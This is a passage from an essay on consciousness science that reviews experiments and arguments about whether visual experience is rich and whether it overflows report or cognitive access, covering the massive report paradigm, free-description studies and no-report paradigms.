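Orlandi objects that more open questions do not always reveal more. In a study by Simons and colleagues (2000), people watched a scene that changed gradually and could report any change they noticed, but they still missed a great deal. Orlandi also cites a version of Sperling's task that used the orientation of line segments instead of letters. This example is weaker because people still had to say whether something had changed, which is the kind of restricted answer that Haun and colleagues complain about.

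Haun and colleagues largely concede the point about blindness. They discuss the video in which viewers concentrate on people passing a ball while someone in a gorilla suit walks among them. Some viewers will not report the gorilla however the experimenter asks, and Haun and colleagues do not claim that inattentional blindness would disappear if people could answer more freely. They accept that the limits of experience may be surprisingly narrow in some respects.

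They add that someone who misses the gorilla still experiences many things that experimenters rarely ask about, such as people moving, the colour of the background, the shape of the display, and where everything is relative to everything else. If all of this counts, missing one gorilla is less surprising. But Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher could accept much of this list, because they already allow that people experience a few attended items and a summary of the rest. To distinguish the two views, an experimenter would need to measure how much specific detail people can report about the parts of a scene they weren't told to watch.

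### Telling a scene from what was not in it

Liang and colleagues, including Tsuchiya, tried to do this with what they call the massive report paradigm. They define the informativeness of an experience as how well a person can distinguish it from other experiences they might have had. In their first experiment, 15 people saw photographs for 133 milliseconds each, followed by scrambled images that cut short further processing. They then saw 20 or 21 patches one at a time, each a ninth the size of the photograph. For each patch, they said whether it had been in the photograph and how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 4. Fifteen of the patches came from unrelated pictures, and nobody saw the same picture or patch twice.

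The main measure was the area under the curve, which can be read as the probability that a person rates a patch from the photograph as more likely to have been there than a patch from elsewhere. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect performance 1. People scored 0.82 overall and 0.79 on the patches furthest from the centre. In the second experiment, 240 people did the task online with six patches per photograph, half of them from unrelated pictures, and scored 0.88 even on the outermost patches. People also tended to be more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes.

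People did much worse when the wrong patch differed only in one object. In one pair of photographs, a girl wore headphones in one version and doughnuts in the other. The area under the curve for telling the original object from its replacement was 0.62 in the first experiment and 0.69 in the second when people had seen the version that made sense, and 0.55 and 0.56 when they had seen the odd one. In 66 of the 136 pairs of photographs in the second experiment, people could not reliably tell the original from the replacement whichever version they had seen.

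Guesswork may partly explain the gap between the sensible and odd versions. Someone who remembered only that a girl was listening to music would accept the headphones and reject the doughnuts, whichever the photograph showed. Such guesses would raise the score for sensible photographs and push the score for odd ones below 0.5. People scored slightly above 0.5 on the odd photographs, so they must have seen a little more than the scene's overall meaning in at least some pictures. Larger objects were easier to tell apart, and some filled more than a third of the picture.

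The high scores on unrelated patches are therefore harder to interpret than they look. People who remember that a photograph showed a sunny beach can use that one fact to reject any number of patches of kitchens, forests and streets at night. The same is true of the observer who knows that Sperling's card did not show the president. Liang and colleagues suggest a good follow-up experiment with scrambled patches that keep only the summary statistics of the originals. If people could not tell these from the real patches in the periphery, their success would probably depend on summaries.

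It also matters how much information people actually give in a trial. As an illustration, suppose that someone correctly names four letters, each of which could equally well have been any of 25. Each letter carries log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits, so the four together carry about 18.6 bits. Now suppose that someone gives six yes-or-no answers, each with 80% accuracy, where yes and no are equally likely and the errors are independent. Each answer carries

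1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits,

and all six carry about 1.7 bits. Confidence ratings would add something, but probably not enough to close the gap. The massive report paradigm greatly widens the range of things an experimenter can ask about, but it doesn't capture more information per trial than Sperling did with a pencil and paper.

### Describing a picture in five words

A second study from Tsuchiya's group came closer to the free descriptions that the commentary recommends. In *What can we experience and report on a rapidly presented image?*, Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 600 people recruited online. Each person saw 21 images from a set of 420, nearly all natural scenes, for 67, 133 or 267 milliseconds. After each image, they typed up to five words and rated their confidence in each word from 1 to 5.

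The researchers scored each word by "intersubjective agreement" rather than as right or wrong. This index compares how often other viewers used the word for that image with how often they used it for the other images. A word used equally often for every image scores about 0.5, and a word used for only one image scores 1 for that image. When ten people saw a picture of the Eiffel Tower for 67 milliseconds, six typed "eiffel-tower", and nobody typed it for any other image, so it scored 1. "Grass" scored 0.84 for the same picture.

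The mean score was 0.90, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that people see specific details even in a brief glance. But a high score requires very little agreement. If two viewers out of 30 use a word for an image and nobody uses it for any other image, it gets a perfect score, as happened with "life-vest". Zhang and colleagues could not calculate the index for words that only one viewer gave for an image, which made up 70% of the distinct word-image pairs. High-scoring words also need not describe details, since "city" and "street" scored close to 1 for some pictures. The index was only weakly correlated with confidence (0.19), so differences in confidence account for less than 4% of the variation in the scores.

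Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, tested whether the index measures richness. They reasoned that, if it does, it should fall when people see the same pictures blurred or without colour, and they ran six experiments with about 200 people in each. Removing colour did not lower the index in either of their two studies. Blurring made no difference in the first study and lowered the index only from 0.964 to 0.950 in the second. Yet in a separate test, people chose the sharp picture as richer than the blurred one about three-quarters of the time. The correlation with confidence did not reappear in any of the six experiments.

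Their results also suggest other explanations for a high score. Words that are rare in English tended to score higher (the correlation between the index and how common a word was ranged from −0.33 to −0.47). This is not decisive, because a precise word such as "speedboat" is usually rarer than a vague one such as "boat", so people who saw more detail would also use rarer words. A more serious problem is that people sometimes named things that suited the scene but were not in it, such as a horse or a book, so agreement between viewers cannot guarantee that they saw what they named. They were less confident about these words than about words for things that were there, so they had some sense of which was which.

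The result for pictures without colour partly supports the original complaint about restricted answers. Someone can experience a great deal of colour and still type "dog", "beach" and "ball", the same words they would type for a grey version of the picture. Five words may be too few to express the difference, in which case the index is weak evidence for or against rich experience.

One of the images was a letter array like Sperling's, which participants had no reason to expect among the natural scenes. Zhang and colleagues predicted general descriptions such as "letters" or "alphabets", but people almost always typed individual letters from the array. This counts against the idea that people get only a gist from such a display when they don't know what is coming. It also fits poorly with the 2017 commentary, because people who were free to mention rows, columns or the bright background reported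 letters, the same category Sperling had asked about.

The five-word limit may also explain this, since letters are an obvious way to fill five boxes and spatial relations are hard to put into single words. To test the prediction fairly, an experimenter would have to let people describe the array at length, then check whether their descriptions of its layout could distinguish it from other arrays with the same number of rows and columns.

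## What the paper implies for overflow and for tests that rely on report

Readers disagree about whether the paper supports Block's thesis that experience overflows access. In their commentary for the Brains Blog, Giron, Lau and Knotts read it as favouring accounts that trust introspection, such as Block's. In another commentary there, Phillips thinks it suggests that experience is both rich and accessible. Psychophysical experiments can detect only what people can use, since someone who could not use a difference between two stimuli would do no better than chance at telling them apart. If such experiments support people's reports of rich experience, that experience must be accessible to cognition.

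The text gives more support to Phillips. Haun and colleagues never use the word "overflow" in their argument, and they cite Block only on peripheral colour. They say people leave details unreported "simply because they are not asked", which implies that people could report them if asked. Liang, Gallagher and Tsuchiya say they are neutral on overflow in their 2022 massive report study.

However, the explanation does not exclude overflow, because Block also accepts that Sperling's observers could have reported any one row. Haun and colleagues do not say whether people could report all the neglected details of a scene at once, or only a few at a time.

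Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, explains why richness and overflow are easy to confuse. Opponents of overflow often hold the access hypothesis, that a state is conscious only if its content is directly available for tasks such as reporting, reasoning and acting. Rich experience conflicts with this hypothesis only if we also assume that accessing something means holding it in working memory, and that working memory holds only about four items. Peter Carruthers rejects the first assumption. He argues that the brain can also broadcast what is currently in front of the eyes, and that this broadcast can include far more than working memory holds because the incoming signal sustains it. Gross and Flombaum reject the second, and treat working memory as a resource that people can spread over any number of items. Phillips regards both proposals as controversial.

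In 2025, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues argued in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that experience can overflow report but not access. They propose that content becomes conscious only when the brain both encodes it in a suitable form and accesses it. They treat reporting as a further step, which memory and language can limit. This would suit the 2017 paper well, but because Mudrik and colleagues define all unaccessed content as unconscious, no experiment could show experience overflowing access.

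### Confidence about cued items

Haun and colleagues do cite one study that bears directly on overflow. Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2014), from the Amsterdam group whose rectangle experiments Block relies on, tested whether people judge the contents of brief sensory memory as accurately as those of working memory. Participants again had to say whether one rectangle had turned between two arrays. In two conditions, a cue marked that rectangle 50 milliseconds or one second after the first array disappeared. In the working-memory condition, the cue came after the second array had appeared and probably overwritten any fragile memory of the first. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer.

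Participants could keep track of around ten rectangles with an early cue and just under six with a late one, and their confidence matched their accuracy about equally well in both cases. Vandenbroucke and colleagues concluded that the extra items were conscious. Haun and colleagues agree, and say the result debunks the claim that memory for these items is unconscious or illusory. But they also describe the contents of this memory as accessible to introspection, so even here they do not clearly commit to overflow.

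Phillips objects that participants rated their confidence only about cued rectangles. The cue directs attention to an item and makes it available for report, so both sides would expect people to judge it well. The two sides disagree about the other rectangles. People did well whichever rectangle was cued, so information about most of them must have survived until the cue appeared. But without a cue, people cannot detect changes to most of the rectangles, and they may be equally unable to judge their memory of them.

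The objection seems right. The study makes it unlikely that people were answering from hunches they had no insight into, but it leaves open Cohen and Dennett's proposal that an item becomes conscious only when the cue arrives. Phillips suggests that the original rectangle may never become conscious at all, and that its counterpart in the second array merely looks familiar or unfamiliar. Giron, Lau and Knotts take a bias the same study found in how readily people reported detecting things as evidence of subjective inflation.

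### The case against overflow

In *No watershed for overflow*, Phillips (2015) gives opponents of overflow a general reply to such experiments. They can accept everything the experimenters say about the information in the brain, and deny only that all of it is conscious. One of his examples is a 2014 experiment by Bronfman and colleagues, in which people saw 24 coloured letters in four rows and had to name a letter from a row they knew about in advance. They could also judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, without getting worse at naming letters. Bronfman and colleagues argued that nobody could judge this variety without registering the individual colours, and that people must have been conscious of those colours.

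Phillips accepts that the brain registers the colours but not that people are conscious of each one. They might experience a row of variously coloured letters without experiencing, say, a cyan B or an orange K. *Impoverished or rich consciousness outside attentional focus* (2019) later defends the overflow reading by appealing to conceptual considerations and to consistency with neuroscience and phenomenology. This fits Phillips's view that the data alone cannot settle the matter.

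Block complains that an experience of letters without specific shapes is hard to understand. Phillips replies that Block himself exposed a similar mistake in 1983, in a debate about mental images. Block called it the photographic fallacy, the assumption that a picture must be definite in every visual respect. A pencil sketch, for instance, can show a man's hair without showing what colour it is. The same point weakens Haun and colleagues' claim that they cannot conceive of experiencing discs with no definite colour, though it does not show that anyone actually has such an experience.

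Ward (2018), in *Downgraded phenomenology*, argues that overflow theorists can keep their thesis only by giving up the richness that made it attractive. Ward and colleagues repeated the experiment with coloured letters, but on half the trials they shuffled the colours of the 18 letters in the other rows. Participants could still judge how varied the colours were, but none of the 12 people in either of two experiments noticed any of the 3,456 colour changes over 192 trials. Ward admits that participants might have seen every colour but failed to store it for comparison. Phillips adds that both sides should expect this result, since both accept that the individual colours do not reach working memory.

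Another of Ward's experiments avoids the problem of memory. People counted how often white Ls crossed the middle of a screen, and many failed to notice a dark red cross that passed through. The experimenters then told them to press the space bar as soon as they saw anything unexpected, and showed the cross on several more trials. On the last trial, half the participants saw the cross and half saw a blue E moving in the opposite direction. More people missed the E than the cross. Participants only had to press a key while the E was on the screen, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the misses.

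Ward concludes that these people did not perceive the E. If they did experience it, they could not report it or pick it out of a line-up afterwards, and Ward doubts that such an experience should be called rich. Block could reply that they experienced the E but could not access it, which is different from forgetting it. But he would then lose the testimony that the case for overflow relies on, since these people do not say that they saw the E.

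This is less of a problem for someone who thinks experience is rich and accessible, because details that people could report if asked have a use. But the experiment is evidence that not every omission happens because nobody asked, since the experimenters had asked these participants to report anything unexpected.

### Richness and the prefrontal cortex

Some writers also use the richness of experience as evidence about where in the brain it arises. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps control attention, working memory and planning. On some theories it also supplies the content of visual experience, so a person experiences red only when the prefrontal cortex represents red. *An embarrassment of richnesses* points out that the prefrontal cortex would then have to represent everything a person experiences at each moment, from the fine lines on a palm at the centre of vision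 to the colour or brightness of every other part of the scene. Yet people can usually attend to only four or five objects at once, or eight if these are far apart, and can hold three or four in working memory. The article tentatively concludes that the content comes from elsewhere, probably the visual areas.

The argument assumes that experience is about as rich as it seems, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts this. Haun and colleagues argue that someone who misses the gorilla may still experience a black moving shape, just not *as* a gorilla. This is possible, but the evidence does not establish it. They also consider whether the content could come from metacognition (people's assessment of their own perceptions), but doubt that metacognition covers enough of the scene. However, they acknowledge that experimenters usually ask about only one or two perceptions at a time. This is the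 kind of limitation they complain about, and it makes the true capacity of metacognition hard to judge.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish overflow. The article leaves aside theories on which the visual areas supply the content and a connection to the prefrontal cortex makes it conscious. If one of these theories is true, experience could be rich and still depend on access.

### Experiments without reports

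Haun and colleagues end their paper by criticizing research on the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain mechanisms sufficient for a given experience. They think that reliance on button presses has led many scientists to confuse these correlates with the neural correlates of reporting simple categories. For example, if someone in a brain scanner presses a button whenever they see a face, the activity on those trials may come from seeing the face, but also from deciding that it is a face, remembering the instructions and preparing to press.

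A no-report paradigm tries to avoid this by inferring what a person experiences without asking on each trial. Phillips discusses an experiment by Frässle and colleagues on binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the person's experience alternates between the two. The researchers used involuntary eye movements and pupil size to detect the switches. When people reported the switches, the researchers found additional activity in frontal areas. When people only watched, activity was mostly confined to areas further back, although some frontal regions still responded.

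Phillips doubts that such results show that consciousness is independent of the frontal areas. Researchers usually include a comparison condition that imitates the switches by alternating ordinary images on the screen. They then subtract the brain activity in this condition from the activity during rivalry. If every conscious perception requires frontal activity, that activity will be present in both conditions and the subtraction will remove it. The method can help show which areas cause a switch, but not which areas are necessary for an experience.

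According to Mudrik and colleagues, removing the need to report typically reduces prefrontal activity greatly and leaves activity in sensory areas largely unchanged. But most of these studies still find that parts of the prefrontal cortex are linked with conscious vision. These results partly support the complaint by Haun and colleagues, since reporting seems to account for much of the frontal activity in earlier studies, but they do not show that sensory areas are sufficient for consciousness.

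These experiments also do little to measure richness. In binocular rivalry, eye movements show only which of two images a person sees, which is no more informative than a button press. The experiments also depend on reports indirectly, because researchers need evidence that a given eye movement goes with a given experience, and the obvious way to get it is to ask people.

### What silence shows

If Haun and colleagues are right, a report sets a lower bound on what someone experiences. An observer who names four letters may have experienced those letters and much else. But the bound holds only if the report comes from the experience. A report can overstate what someone saw, because people can name things that were not there, or choose correctly between two answers by guessing or through unconscious processing.

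How much silence counts against an experience depends on how likely the person would have been to mention it. This can be expressed as a ratio:

P(silence | experienced) / P(silence | not experienced)

If nobody asks about the background of Sperling's card, people will probably not mention it whether they experienced it or not. The ratio is then close to 1, so their silence is little evidence either way. Suppose instead that an experimenter asks about a feature, and that 90% of people who experienced it would report it, compared with 5% of those who did not. The ratio is then 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.11, so silence reduces the odds that someone experienced the feature to about a tenth of their previous value.

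An overflow theorist would dispute the 90% figure. If people have experiences they cannot access, they will often fail to report them even when asked, and the ratio will be closer to 1. To measure the true figure, researchers would need to know what people had experienced without relying on their reports. Phillips thinks nobody yet knows how to do this.

None of this implies that someone who reports nothing is conscious, because uninformative silence is not evidence for an experience either. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, including Haun and Tononi, 2021) describes unresponsive patients who are probably conscious. When researchers ask them to imagine different scenes, the appropriate areas of their cortex become active. This response, which ordinary bedside tests would miss, is the evidence that they are conscious. The 2021 paper also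 notes that a suitably equipped robot could do better on a neurological examination than many conscious patients, but does not treat this as a reason to think the robot more conscious. The 2017 paper does not discuss machines.

### Checking reports against a theory

The paper also does not imply that researchers can do without reports. People's descriptions of letters, photographs and coloured disks are the main evidence that experience is rich. Ellia and colleagues accept reports as "convenient proxies" for consciousness, but object to treating them as the gold standard, because people must have an experience before they can report it. This is true, but researchers still need reports, just as anyone who wants to know the temperature needs a thermometer reading, even though the reading depends on the temperature.

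Ellia and colleagues propose to go beyond report with integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's theory that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a physical system. They first use introspection to identify properties of every experience (for example, that it is a single whole made up of parts) and of particular experiences (for example, that visual space feels extended). They then try to explain these properties by the causal structure of the relevant part of the brain, and test the explanation against behaviour and brain activity.

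Ellia and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a dark screen on which a few dashed ovals appear. The viewer can report where each one is. When dozens appear at once, the viewer can still report that there are ovals all over the screen, but not where each one is or which ones overlap. They object that an investigator who relies on these reports will credit the viewer with only a handful of ovals and a background, and will explain what the viewer can do rather than what the experience is like. But a sparse theorist would ask why we should think the viewer experienced the position of every oval. If the answer is that introspection reveals it, the example assumes what is in dispute.

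Haun and colleagues also suggest using theories to calibrate new ways of analysing reports. If a theory predicts a certain experience, and the analysis of people's reports suggests that they had it, researchers can trust the analysis more. This could easily become circular. Suppose that IIT predicts a rich experience of space, and that researchers keep the methods that find one and reject the rest as insensitive. The results will then agree with IIT whether or not it is true, so they cannot count as evidence for it.

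The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed a way to go beyond report without starting from a theory like IIT. Researchers would look for signs of consciousness that tend to occur together. If the signs formed two clusters, Shea would take one to indicate phenomenal consciousness and the other cognitive access. That would be some evidence that one can occur without the other. Phillips replies that an opponent of overflow could accept both clusters but regard the first as a sign of information that is not yet conscious.

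Researchers can at least calibrate their methods on cases where the rival theories agree, as Hirschhorn and Mudrik did with sharp and blurred pictures. Theorists who think experience is rich and those who think it is sparse would both expect a sharp picture to produce a richer experience than a blurred one, so a measure that hardly distinguishes the two is suspect whichever view is correct.
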